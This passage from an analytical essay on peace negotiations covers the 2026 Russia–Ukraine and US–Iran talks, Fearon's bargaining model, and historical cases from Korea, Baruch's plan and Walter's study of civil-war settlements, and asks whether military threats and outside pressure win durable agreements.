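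In Geneva, separate groups handled military and political questions. Medinsky was back in charge of the Russian side, and the military group kept making progress. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that the officers had "basically agreed on pretty much everything" about monitoring a ceasefire, if the political will existed (Vakulina, *Ukraine-US-Russia talks*, 2026). The plan would rely on drones under American leadership. The political group stalled, and two sources blamed Medinsky's positions (Euromaidan Press, *Geneva talks hit impasse over Medinsky's demands*, 2026). That evening Zelenskyy called the overall result insufficient (DW, 2026).

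These talks do not establish that Admiral Kostyukov was a better negotiator than Medinsky, the presidential aide. The Kremlin had said beforehand that Geneva would cover more issues than Abu Dhabi, so the agenda changed along with the head of the delegation. Russia was also already demanding the Donbas in January, when Kostyukov led. And most of what is known about the officers' progress comes from Zelenskyy, who had reason to present Russia's politicians as the obstacle. Medinsky told reporters only that the talks were "difficult but businesslike" (Keaten and Novikov, 2026, *No breakthrough on bridging differences between Russia and Ukraine, envoys signal*).

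Zelenskyy feared that Moscow had brought Medinsky back to delay the talks. If he was right, Medinsky's return was a sign that Russia did not want a deal, and a more agreeable head of delegation would have had the same instructions.

The talks have reliably produced only prisoner exchanges, which offer little evidence about who should lead. Medinsky's delegation agreed in May 2025 to exchange 1,000 prisoners from each side (The Moscow Times, *Russia and Ukraine Agree to Prisoner Swap After First Direct Talks*, 2025), and Kostyukov's agreed to 157 the following February. Between April and June 2026, the two countries exchanged more than 900 people from each side even though the war between the United States and Iran had paused the three-way talks.

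A subject that looks humanitarian or technical in one war can be deeply political in another. Russia and Ukraine each want their own prisoners back and can swap them one for one. In the Korean War talks at Panmunjom, prisoners were the hardest item on the agenda because the two sides disagreed over what to do with men who refused to return.

### Which comes first, the ceasefire or the settlement?

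The officers may know how to monitor a ceasefire, but there isn't one, mainly because the two governments disagree about whether a ceasefire or an agreement should come first. After the July 2025 round, Umerov asked for a full and unconditional ceasefire as the basis for further talks, according to Meduza's *More swaps but no deal* (2025). Moscow wants a comprehensive agreement before it commits to a truce, Keaten and Novikov note. It has offered shorter pauses, including ceasefires of 24 to 48 hours at the July round, OSW (2025) reported.

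At the same meeting Medinsky suggested separate working groups for political, humanitarian and military issues, with specialists from the military agencies in the military group, according to Interfax's *Moscow offers Kiev to create working groups for political, humanitarian, military issues* (2025). The Geneva round looked rather like this. But dividing the work helps much less if no group's result can take effect until the others have finished. In Korea both sides accepted that the armistice would come before the conference, so the officers' work could end the fighting even though the conference failed. The officers in Geneva may have drafted a good plan, but Russia won't let it take effect until the dispute over the Donbas is settled.

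The November round did not change this. Its agenda included a halt to strikes on energy facilities and safer shipping in the Black Sea, fairly narrow subjects that officers could work out in detail. But the round ended without agreement on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees, according to Xinhua's *What to know about Russia-U.S.-Ukraine trilateral talks in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The American negotiators themselves judged that the two sides do not trust each other, according to Meduza's *Russia–Ukraine peace talks conclude in Abu Dhabi with prisoner exchange agreement* (2026).

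By 4 December nobody had set a date for the next round, although the sides had promised to invite European governments. The Kyiv Independent's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* reports that American lawmakers were urging the White House to remove Witkoff, and that Senator Chris Coons said he had the impression that Witkoff and Kushner "don't have a plan". Access to the president gets an envoy into meetings, but it may be less useful when the dispute is over monitoring zones and withdrawal lines. That is presumably one reason Grynkewich keeps joining Witkoff and Kushner.

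### Nobody seems to have counted

Five cases can't show how often officers succeed, and no published dataset seems to record negotiators' professions across peace talks. The PA-X database at the University of Edinburgh holds the texts of about 2,000 peace agreements, the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset covers some 2,200 ceasefires between 1989 and 2020, and Jacob Bercovitch's data on mediation record each mediator's identity and rank. None of the three records whether the negotiators on each side were officers, diplomats or politicians.

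Somebody could build such a dataset, since many agreements name their signatories, but the names alone would mislead. The dataset would list a colonel for Jordan, although the king did the bargaining, and two generals for China, but not Li Kenong, who directed them from the next room. A useful dataset would also have to record each negotiator's mandate and whether the talks concerned a ceasefire, an armistice or a settlement, since officers often handle the easier stage.

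### When there is no war to stop

The cases support a division of labour, although a looser one than "soldiers for military questions, diplomats for political ones". Officers could settle a question when their governments could accept several answers. Both sides in Korea could accept a line along the front, and neither the Colombian government nor the guerrillas cared greatly whether there were 23 assembly zones or 25. When each government could accept only its own answer, as with the Korean prisoners or the Donbas, the officers had to wait for their leaders.

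Political leaders also had to follow the talks closely enough to notice when a technical matter had become political. The Colombian process handled this best, because its technical group reported to the main negotiators, who were meeting in the same city. At Kilometre 101, the generals' negotiations diverged from what their governments wanted, and the governments closed the talks.

Part of this depends on the war itself. Peace negotiators want to stop the fighting, and an officer can promise to stop it and then give the order. In peacetime talks about what companies do, officers have no such power and no obvious first stage to run. The closest equivalent to that stage is a set of rules for avoiding incidents, like the one the American and Soviet navies agreed on in 1972.

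In wartime, officers could also negotiate on behalf of governments that did not recognise each other, because a meeting between generals did not imply recognition. The United States did not recognise Communist China in 1951, and Egypt did not recognise Israel in 1949 or 1973. This use mostly disappears in peacetime, because governments with embassies in each other's capitals don't need it.

Governments at war also have more reason to finish talks. Casualties mounted throughout the Korean armistice negotiations, which pushed both sides to reach an agreement, though it still took two years. States at peace can let talks drift for a decade without much visible harm, so they may need a deadline or a persistent political leader more than a particular kind of negotiator.

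The problem of which issues to settle first applies more directly to AI negotiations. The United States and China could open a line for warning each other about AI incidents long before they agree on any limit to development, but only if both accept that the line doesn't have to wait for that agreement.

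## Do military threats win concessions at the table?

Military threats sometimes win concessions. In the largest collection of cases, the threatened state gave in fully about four times out of ten, and less often when the challenger outspent it on armed forces. What each side would get by fighting helps explain why a state might defy a much stronger opponent.

### What a threat changes

Wars destroy things, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end would both do better to agree on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) built the standard model of bargaining between states on this observation.

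Suppose states A and B are dividing a territory worth 1 in total. If they fought, A would win all of it with probability 0.6, and the war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side. So fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A will refuse any deal that gives it less than 0.5, and B will refuse any that gives A more than 0.7. Both prefer anything in between to war, and this interval is the bargaining range. Its width, 0.2, equals the total damage from the war.

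A then moves two armoured divisions to the border, which raises its chance of winning to 0.7. Fighting is now worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, so the range rises to 0.6–0.8.

Even a deployment that makes a government much stronger may not win it a better deal. After the deployment, war is worth 0.6 to A. If A held 0.55 of the territory before, it can now credibly demand more, because it would rather fight than keep 0.55. But if A already held 0.65, B has no reason to give anything up, because A still prefers keeping 0.65 to fighting.

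Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of winning, so a government that cares little about a territory has a high cost of war even if it would lose few soldiers. If A's cost were 0.5 instead of 0.1, fighting would be worth only 0.2 to it even with the two divisions in place, and B could safely ignore the divisions.

One reason threats end in war is that the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8, while B has hidden anti-tank missiles and puts A's chance at 0.5. A will demand at least 0.7, and B will give up at most 0.6. In general, a deal is possible only if A's estimate exceeds B's by no more than the two sides' combined losses from a war. B could tell A about the missiles, but A has little reason to believe it, because B would claim to have them either way. Moving troops can help, because a bluffing government will be more reluctant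 to pay for the move.

The other main reason in Fearon's account is the commitment problem, which is worst when power is shifting quickly.

### Why B may refuse a good offer

Now suppose A demands a deal that leaves B with 0.3, while fighting is worth only 0.2 to B. But the deal requires B to hand over the hills that protect its capital, and B fears that A will then make a second demand that leaves it with 0.1. If B puts the chance of this at *q*, complying is worth 0.3(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q*, or 0.3 − 0.2*q*. This is less than 0.2 when *q* is above one half, so B refuses if it thinks a second demand is more likely than not, even though it fully believes A's threat.

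The hills matter because B would fight on worse terms after giving them up. If it could still fight on the same terms, it could accept the first demand and resist the second, and would lose nothing by trying.

A bigger threat can make a concession less likely. Say B puts the chance of a second demand at 0.4, so complying is worth 0.22 and B is ready to give in. A then deploys bombers that would double B's losses in a war, which cuts the value of fighting to 0.1. But B also takes the bombers as a sign that A wants everything, and now sees a 0.7 chance of a second demand that would leave it with nothing. Complying is now worth 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is less than the value of fighting, so B fights.

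In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so, because a strong state can easily make new demands once the first are met. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro say that Thomas Schelling stressed the need for assurance in *Arms and Influence* (1966), but that later scholars mostly studied how to make threats believable.

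Cebul and colleagues tested the idea on 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States was militarily superior in the region. They also varied whether China had kept to an earlier deal with Vietnam over another group of islands or had gone on to press Vietnam for more. Respondents believed China's threats more and its promises less when China was militarily superior. They believed its promises of restraint more when it had kept its deal with Vietnam.

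Respondents were randomly assigned to read different versions, so the differences probably do come from power and past behaviour. But they were members of the public with nothing to lose from their answers, and the hypothetical demand was for islands that few Americans could locate. A president whose own capital was under threat might think mainly about the threat.

Real cases give some support to the idea that states resist threats when they expect further demands. Cebul and colleagues cite Todd Sechser's finding that states resisted more when the challenger was nearby, could send its forces far from home or had attacked them before, all of which make further demands more likely. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly asked for assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him, and gave up Libya's nuclear programme after he got them. In 2011 the United States joined a military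 intervention against his government. The next ruler who receives such an assurance will probably remember that intervention, whether or not it broke the promise.

*The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a study in Stanford's archive, uses more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue every verbal threat and military mobilisation that an American president has used to compel another state since 1970. Its results call into question theories about assurances, as well as those about reputation and costly signals. The importance of assurance is well supported by theory and experiments, but the historical evidence is disputed.

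### How often do threats work?

Researchers have reported success rates anywhere from about 20 to 73 per cent, largely because they counted different things.

| Study | What it counts | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blechman and Kaplan | American shows of force, 1946–75 | 33 studied closely | 73% after six months, 44% after three years |
| Art and Cronin | American threats and limited force, mostly after the Cold War | 15 | About 20% |
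| Sechser (2011) | Explicit demands backed by threats of force, 1918–2001 | 210 | 41% |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | The same threats, by pairs of states | 242 | 20% for nuclear-armed challengers, 32% for others |

Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan compiled the earliest of these records in *Force Without War* (1978). They identified 215 occasions on which the United States used its armed forces to influence another government without fighting a war, for example by sending an aircraft carrier towards a crisis, and examined 33 in detail. The high success rate after six months covers several kinds of goal. Deployments meant to reassure an ally or encourage a government to carry on as before worked better than attempts to make a government change course. The fall to 44 per cent after three years suggests that many of the gains were temporary, although events unrelated to the deployments may also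 have contributed.

According to the U.S. Institute of Peace's *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy*, Robert Art and Patrick Cronin's book covers only compellence, which it calls coercive diplomacy, and examines eight episodes since the end of the Cold War. Cebul and colleagues count 15 cases in the book, presumably because some episodes involved more than one attempt, and find no complete success among them. Art said that the United States had met its objective 20 per cent of the time, the U.S. Institute of Peace reported. These findings are consistent if three of the 15 cases were partial successes. Art also warned that success was hard to define because governments often change their objectives partway through.

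The definition of failure matters as much. *Coercive Diplomacy* (Jakobsen 2007) counts the 2001 American campaign against the Taliban as a failure of coercive diplomacy from the moment the United States escalated from limited force to defeating the regime, even though the American military achieved that aim.

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) applies this distinction most strictly. Its dataset includes a case only if one state explicitly demanded a material change from another, such as handing over a province or releasing prisoners, and threatened force if it refused. It excludes threats made during a war, threats against rebels, and demands that a state accept a seizure that has already happened. Targets complied in full with 87 of the 210 threats. The 1990 demand that Iraq leave Kuwait counts as a failure because Saddam Hussein refused and the coalition had to drive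 his army out.

In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) use the same threats but also require, for a success, that the challenger got its way without using force. This lowers the overall success rate to a little over 30 per cent. They also count each pair of challenger and target separately, so a joint threat by several countries appears several times. Perkovich (2017), in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, notes that three of the ten successes by nuclear-armed states are the same event, the withdrawal of Serb heavy artillery from around Sarajevo, counted once each for the United States, Britain and France. Some failures are also counted more than once. Because there are only ten successes, counting Sarajevo once would noticeably change the rate.

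### Strong states, weak results

In Sechser's data, threats accompanied by mobilisations or conspicuous manoeuvres succeeded 50 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for threats without them, which seems to show that displaying force helps. Yet, in apparent contradiction, challengers that spent more on their armed forces than their targets succeeded in only 36 per cent of cases, compared with 60 per cent for challengers that spent less.

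The first pattern fits the idea that troop movements separate serious threats from bluffs. It may also reflect the selection effect, since governments probably mobilise when they care most about winning, and the target may have given way because of that determination. Moving troops without that determination might achieve much less than the 50 per cent figure suggests. Also, only 48 threats were made without a demonstration, and six of them succeeded.

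The second pattern could come from the assurance problem, because a target has more reason to expect further demands from a stronger state. But it could just as well come from which disputes lead to threats. A small country often gives a powerful neighbour what it wants before anybody makes a threat, and the data don't include these successes. Strong states' recorded threats therefore went to the governments most determined to resist. A weak state will seldom threaten a stronger one unless it has good reason to think it will win.

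Sechser and Fuhrmann examined how far this problem distorts their results on nuclear weapons. They found that 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or who governs the target, compared with 72 per cent for other states. We would expect the reverse if nuclear states mostly made threats in the hardest disputes. The failures also include demands that a target could have met with little harm to its security, such as the American demand that North Korea release the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968. Sechser and Fuhrmann then estimated the chance of a threat being made and the chance of its success together in one statistical model, and still found no nuclear advantage.

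These checks make it less plausible that selection explains everything. But they measure difficulty crudely, by the type of issue. A demand to hand over a terrorist leader counts as a policy matter, though the government sheltering him may see giving him up as a betrayal of its principles.

After controlling for the military balance and other factors, the estimated probability of success was 29 per cent for nuclear challengers and 41 per cent for others, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence therefore supports the view that nuclear weapons do little to help a demand succeed, but not that they make success less likely. One reason they help so little is that they can destroy a city but can't seize a province or free a hostage. Another is that the target knows the challenger would lose far more by using them than it would gain from most demands.

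None of the four studies includes demands made without a threat, so they can't show how much the threats added. Sechser and Fuhrmann came closest to filling this gap for nuclear weapons by examining 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, whether or not anyone had made a threat. Perkovich reports their finding that nuclear-armed states won concessions in negotiations at a rate of 35 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for other states.

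### When the fighting has already started

Sechser leaves out wartime threats because threatening to start a war is different from threatening to continue one. Eric Min, a political scientist who has compiled data on negotiations in interstate wars over two centuries, studied wartime negotiations in *Painful Words* (2021). He compared transcripts of the Korean armistice talks with daily military reports and used machine learning to separate serious bargaining from posturing.

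The delegates negotiated more seriously when the front was moving a lot or when casualties were high. But when both happened at once, they postured more. Min's explanation is that heavy fighting with no clear direction makes each side anxious to show that it isn't desperate, so it becomes more stubborn in the talks. The results come from one war with unusually complete records, and they depend on human judgments about what counts as posturing, which were used to train the software.

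In his later book, *Words of War* (2025), Min argues more generally that talks tend to end wars when the fighting has shown who is winning. When it hasn't, governments may still agree to talk under outside pressure, but they use the talks to rearm or to make the enemy look unreasonable. In the bargaining model, a decisive battle brings the two sides' estimates of who will win closer together, while a bloody but inconclusive one lets each side go on believing it will win. An offensive timed to coincide with talks may therefore delay an agreement if it does a lot of damage without showing who is winning.

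### The bomb in Byrnes's pocket

Only the United States had atomic bombs from August 1945 until August 1949, but its diplomats did not win concessions easily. This suggests that superior force does not reliably produce them.

James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, expected the atomic bomb to help him when the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that Byrnes looked forward to having "the presence of the bomb in his pocket". The ministers had come to draft peace treaties with Italy, Finland and Germany's former allies in the Balkans, and Byrnes wanted the Soviet Union to let more representative governments take power in Romania and Bulgaria.

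The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, raised the subject first, asking Byrnes at a reception whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes joked that he would pull one out of his hip pocket if Molotov didn't stop stalling. Molotov laughed, but he still refused to change the two governments, demanded a share in the occupation of Japan and disputed the right of France and China to discuss the Balkan treaties. The conference broke up on 2 October without completing any of the treaties.

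In December Byrnes went to Moscow and gave up most of what he had wanted. He agreed that the United States would recognise the Romanian and Bulgarian governments if each took in two opposition politicians. In return the Soviet Union accepted American control of Japan in practice and agreed to support a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

The model can explain this. The bomb greatly increased the damage the United States could do, but Americans wanted their soldiers home and did not want to fight a recent ally over who governed Bulgaria. The losses from a war would have far outweighed such a small prize, so Stalin could assume that Byrnes would not use the bomb. The United States also had only about nine bombs even in mid-1946, though Stalin may not have known how few.

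The historian David Holloway adds a second explanation in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). He argues that even without an explicit threat, Soviet leaders became less cooperative because they thought giving way would invite more pressure. Holloway also thinks the bomb made Stalin more cautious about using force. If so, the American nuclear monopoly may have helped with deterrence even though it failed to win concessions.

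Truman suggested in his memoirs that a threat to use the atomic bomb had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946. According to Perkovich, he never made such a threat, so anyone relying on the memoirs would wrongly count Iran as a success for atomic diplomacy.

### Baruch's punishment clause

The agreement in Moscow to create an atomic energy commission gave the United States another chance to use its monopoly, this time in designing a treaty. In March 1946 a committee led by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, published a plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs, while countries could do less dangerous work themselves.

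The plan relied on early warning rather than punishment. If a country seized the international plants on its territory, other governments would know at once that it wanted a bomb and would have perhaps a year to respond before it had one.

Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch thought it needed "an international law with teeth in it". On 14 June 1946, he proposed to the commission that countries that broke the rules be punished, and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment. Under his proposal, force could be used against countries that broke the treaty.

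Acheson thought the addition was a mistake. If a great power built bombs in secret, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, and removing a veto on paper wouldn't make that decision easier. But the clause let the Soviet Union object that the United States, which could usually count on a majority at the United Nations, wanted a legal licence to attack the Soviet Union.

The order of the steps in Baruch's plan made this worse. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, while the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, starting with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing bombs within three months. Each side wanted the other to give up its protection first. The American navy then tested two atomic bombs at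 Bikini Atoll in July, which probably made it harder for Baruch to present his country as restrained.

The commission approved a version of the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan required Soviet cooperation, so it could not go forward. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Stalin would probably have rejected the plan even without the punishment clause, as Acheson and Lilienthal had drafted it. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he disliked the idea of foreign inspectors as much as the loss of the veto. Baruch's clause made the plan easier to refuse and gave the United States no extra means of enforcing it.

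### Iran: bombing between the rounds

The recent talks with Iran are a different test from the atomic monopoly because the United States has used a great deal of force. The dispute is mainly about enrichment, which increases the share of the type of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power stations need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. Iran has a stockpile enriched to 60 per cent, which it could enrich to weapons grade fairly quickly.

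| Talks | Main American demand | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | No enrichment in Iran, after some wavering | Israeli attack on 13 June, American strikes on 22 June | No nuclear agreement |
| February 2026 | No enrichment | American build-up, then American and Israeli attack on 28 February | No agreement |
| March–June 2026 | No enrichment, later a 20-year suspension | War until a ceasefire on 8 April, then a naval blockade | Memorandum in June |
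| July–November 2026 | Reports conflict | Renewed fighting from July, blockade | No final agreement |

Trump opened the first round with a two-month deadline and a threat of bombing. Israel attacked two days before the sixth meeting was due. Before the second round, the United States assembled its largest force in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and again the talks ended in an attack.

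Iran's clearest concession came in the memorandum of June 2026. American officials who read the draft aloud to journalists said it required Iran at minimum to dilute its enriched uranium (Associated Press, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). In return, the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, and the deal would open the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. But a week later Iran was still refusing to give up enrichment itself (Liebergen, *Iran's uranium enrichment explained*, 2026).

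American officials said diplomats had begun to narrow their differences on four nuclear issues before strikes interrupted the talks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran nuclear deal reportedly saw progress before recent strikes*.

The American position has moved as well. Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, writes that in July 2025 Trump vowed to stop Iranian enrichment, and in April 2026 the White House called enrichment a red line. In May Trump said he would consider a 20-year suspension. In early November the Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported that he had accepted a proposal from Pakistan and Qatar under which Iran could enrich to 3.67 per cent. Iran would dilute its 60 per cent stockpile, let inspectors return and receive between $6 billion and $9 billion of its frozen money, and the United States would end its blockade.

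The report relies on unnamed sources, and later in the month the same channel reported a tougher American position. According to the summary in Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, the United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and not resume enrichment. The offer may have changed within weeks, or one of the reports may be wrong.

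Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for fifteen years and shipped almost all its enriched uranium abroad. In November 2026, after two wars and further fighting, it was willing to discuss its stockpile but refused to let it leave the country. On the stockpile, at least, force had not produced a better offer.

But the comparison isn't entirely fair. Iran also faced threats and severe sanctions before the 2015 agreement, its stockpile was less dangerous then, and Trump gave it a reason to distrust American promises by leaving the agreement in 2018. The bombing also damaged plants that Iranian negotiators had never offered to close. Sechser would record that damage as a military result, separate from compliance, but an American official might reasonably care more about the damage than about how it is classified.

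Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, objected in almost the same terms as the assurance model. He asked what an agreement was worth "if it is violated two months later and war resumes", and pointed out that fighting had begun again 15 days after the June deal. Giving up enriched uranium could also make a second demand harder for Iran to resist. Israel and the United States had twice attacked during talks, so Iran's leaders could reasonably conclude that negotiating would not protect them.

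Araghchi was speaking to a state newspaper, and he would have reason to say this even if he mainly wanted better terms. Iran may value enrichment more than anything Washington has offered. It may also think it can outlast the blockade, because keeping the strait closed hurts the other side too. A believable promise of restraint might win more concessions than another bomber squadron would if Iran fears another attack, but the promise alone would achieve little if Iran expects to win by waiting.

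Some evidence suggests that the two governments disagree about their strength. In late November, Trump claimed "total control" over the strait, according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*, while Iranian authorities still insisted that ships follow their rules there or risk attack.

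## Do agreements reached under outside force last?

A country can threaten force to get something for itself, as the United States does with Iran. An outside power can also use force to push two other sides into a deal, as NATO did in Bosnia in 1995. This can get a treaty signed, but the outside power will probably lose interest eventually, and a side that signed under pressure may then see no reason to comply.

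### Three ways to mediate

Scholars usually divide mediation into three styles. In facilitation, the mediator hosts meetings and carries messages. In formulation, she also proposes terms. In manipulation, she uses rewards and punishments to make the sides accept those terms, which requires leverage such as aid, sanctions or aircraft.

Suppose A and B are fighting over a port. A facilitator tells A that B might accept a joint customs office, and a formulator writes the plan for one. A manipulator offers A a loan to rebuild the docks and threatens to arm B if A walks out of the talks. The same mediator may play all three roles in one week.

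Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006) compared the mediation styles using records of international crises between 1918 and 2001. They looked at whether the sides reached a formal agreement, whether mediation helped calm the crisis, and whether tension fell afterwards. Manipulation had the strongest effect on reaching an agreement and calming the crisis, while facilitation did the most to reduce tension over the longer term.

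But this could be a selection effect, because a powerful government may send its aircraft to the most violent crises, while two sides that already want peace may only need a host. Experiments avoid this problem. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) reports experiments in which the manipulative style again did better than facilitation at managing a crisis. But these experiments can't show whether a deal lasts, because the participants go home the same day.

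EBA (2017), a Swedish committee that evaluates foreign aid, described a similar trade-off in the wider literature. Coercive mediation tends to stop violence faster, but some researchers find that the resulting agreements are worse or break down sooner.

### Why a deal can decay

*Agreement without peace?* (Beardsley 2008) uses crises from the same period to explain how mediation can help at first but do harm later. A mediator makes it easier to find terms that suit both sides now. But as the mediator's influence fades and the sides' demands change, the agreement can prove less durable than one they would have reached alone.

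The bargaining model from the previous section shows how this could happen. Before A moved its divisions to the border, both sides preferred peace to war under any deal that gave A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the territory. Suppose a mediator wants A to accept 0.4 and threatens air strikes that would reduce the value of fighting to A from 0.5 to 0.3. A signs, because 0.4 is now better than fighting. If the aircraft leave two years later, fighting is worth 0.5 to A again, and A has a reason to break the treaty.

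The mediator could have avoided this by pressing for 0.55, which A would still have preferred to war after she left. She could also have kept the aircraft nearby, and then even 0.4 might have held. Pressure is therefore most dangerous when its terms will last only if the pressure continues, and nobody intends to continue it.

American presidents and diplomats pushed hard for the agreements Egypt and Israel reached in the 1970s, and the United States stayed involved afterward. It gave both countries large amounts of aid for decades and sent soldiers to a monitoring force in Sinai. The two countries have not gone to war with each other since 1973. Few mediators have that much money or patience. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *It ain’t over ’til it’s over* notes a common complaint that mediators get a deal and leave others to carry it out.

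Beardsley (2013) argues in *Using the Right Tool for the Job* that several mediators may find it even harder to stay involved than a single mediator would, because they have to coordinate after the war as well as during the talks. Leverage can also trap a side in talks that its enemy is using to stall. Beardsley would therefore mostly reserve heavy pressure for stopping mass killing, when a fragile peace is worth the risk.

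### Ceasefires that outsiders demanded

*Making and Keeping Peace* (2005), by Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen, found that ceasefires between states were significantly more likely to fail if they were reached under third-party pressure. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars in which one side had consistently done better in battle. Werner and Yuen argue that an outsider may stop a war before the fighting has shown who would win, so one side can still believe that another war would get it better terms.

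This inference also has a weakness. Great powers demanded several ceasefires in the wars between Israel and its neighbours, and those countries might have fought again regardless. A few recurring conflicts can greatly affect the results from a small sample.

Virginia Page Fortna, in *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), asked instead whether an agreement's terms affect how long peace lasts. She estimated how the risk of renewed war changed over time after ceasefires between states. Peace tended to last longer with demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions to settle disputes. But governments that already want peace may agree to more of these measures. Fortna tried to account for this by controlling for conditions that make another war more or less likely, such as how the last one ended, but nobody can directly measure how much a government wants peace.

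Werner and Yuen are less optimistic about such measures. They concluded that getting the terms right, and adjusting them as power shifts, may matter more than any rewards and punishments in the agreement. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since a demilitarised zone, for example, can prevent an accidental war but can't make A content with 0.4 when it could get 0.5 by fighting.

The kind of pressure outsiders apply also matters. *Third-party pressure for peace* (Pechenkina 2020) counted any threat or penalty meant to halt the fighting as pressure, and separated pressure that takes little effort to apply from pressure that takes more. Among ceasefires between 1914 and 2001, diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, economic pressure had no long-term effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. The results held when Pechenkina compared similar ceasefires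 with and without pressure.

This weakens the general claim that pressure makes peace fragile. One possible reason for the difference is that a government that has already sent forces can more easily send them again, so the sides have more reason to fear it later than a government that has only made speeches. But governments also use force where they care most about the result, so their continuing interest may explain the longer peace better than the force does.

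The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice* applies Eric Min's research to the war in Ukraine. It predicts that a ceasefire arranged by outsiders without a clear trend in the fighting would need massive foreign involvement to enforce, and would probably still collapse in time.

### What a guarantee protects against

The strongest evidence for outside force concerns its effect after an agreement is signed. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) examines 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. It counts a settlement as successful only if both sides negotiated it and it ended the war for at least five years.

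| Civil wars, 1940–90 | Lasting settlement | Victory for one side |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, with an outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Talks, without a guarantee | 2 | 9 |
| No serious talks | 0 | 24 |

Walter attributes this to a commitment problem. Two states that make peace can each keep an army behind a border, so if one cheats, the other can still fight. The sides in a civil war have to merge into one country, and the rebels usually have to give up their weapons and territory. They might refuse to sign a treaty even if they like all its terms, because the government could attack once they had disarmed. A guarantor makes cheating riskier during the months when one side can't defend itself.

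In Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the rebel alliance signed in 1979 only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers and keep them there until a new government took office. Some of the soldiers stayed with the rebels at the rebels' assembly points. Robert Mugabe, one of the rebel leaders, called this "really vital", because it kept the Rhodesian army from attacking. In Uganda in 1985, the sides agreed on how to share power and build a new army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force, and the sides never carried out the terms.

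Outsiders might guarantee only the deals that would have worked anyway. Walter checked this by looking separately at the 17 wars with serious talks, and guarantees were still strongly linked to success. She also found that the sides often settled political and economic questions first and got stuck on security. They would have had little reason to get stuck there if they had already felt safe.

Still, six cases are few, and one is doubtful. Walter counts the Lebanese war of 1975–76 as settled under the protection of a large Arab force, most of it Syrian, but most historians say that Lebanon's civil war lasted until 1990. Sudan's settlement of 1972 passed the five-year test, but the war resumed in 1983. Walter also concedes that very large foreign forces make it hard to tell a negotiated settlement from an imposed one. But later research by Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild, cited by Caplan (2017)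 in *Why Peace Endures*, also found that guarantees help settlements last, although Caplan sees no consensus on what makes peace endure.

Some rebels have disarmed without armed protection. Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, mediated between Indonesia and the rebels of Aceh in 2005 with no army or aid budget behind him. The rebels gave up their weapons, supervised by unarmed European and South-East Asian monitors, and the peace has lasted. Beardsley attributes part of Ahtisaari's success to the tsunami of December 2004 and Indonesia's military gains, which had already made both sides more willing to settle. Colombia's guerrillas also disarmed under unarmed UN observers.

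In Rwanda, heavy outside pressure and a promise of peacekeepers helped produce the Arusha Accords between the government and Tutsi-led rebels in August 1993. The UN force arrived slowly and had only about 2,500 soldiers. Hutu extremists, whom the negotiators had left out, prepared for mass murder, and in 1994 they and their followers killed perhaps 800,000 people. Beardsley blames the heavy pressure combined with weak follow-through. We can't tell from this case which did more harm, but mediators who expect to send a weak force have good reason not to push people into an agreement that depends on a strong one.

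### Dayton: bombs, infantry and a map

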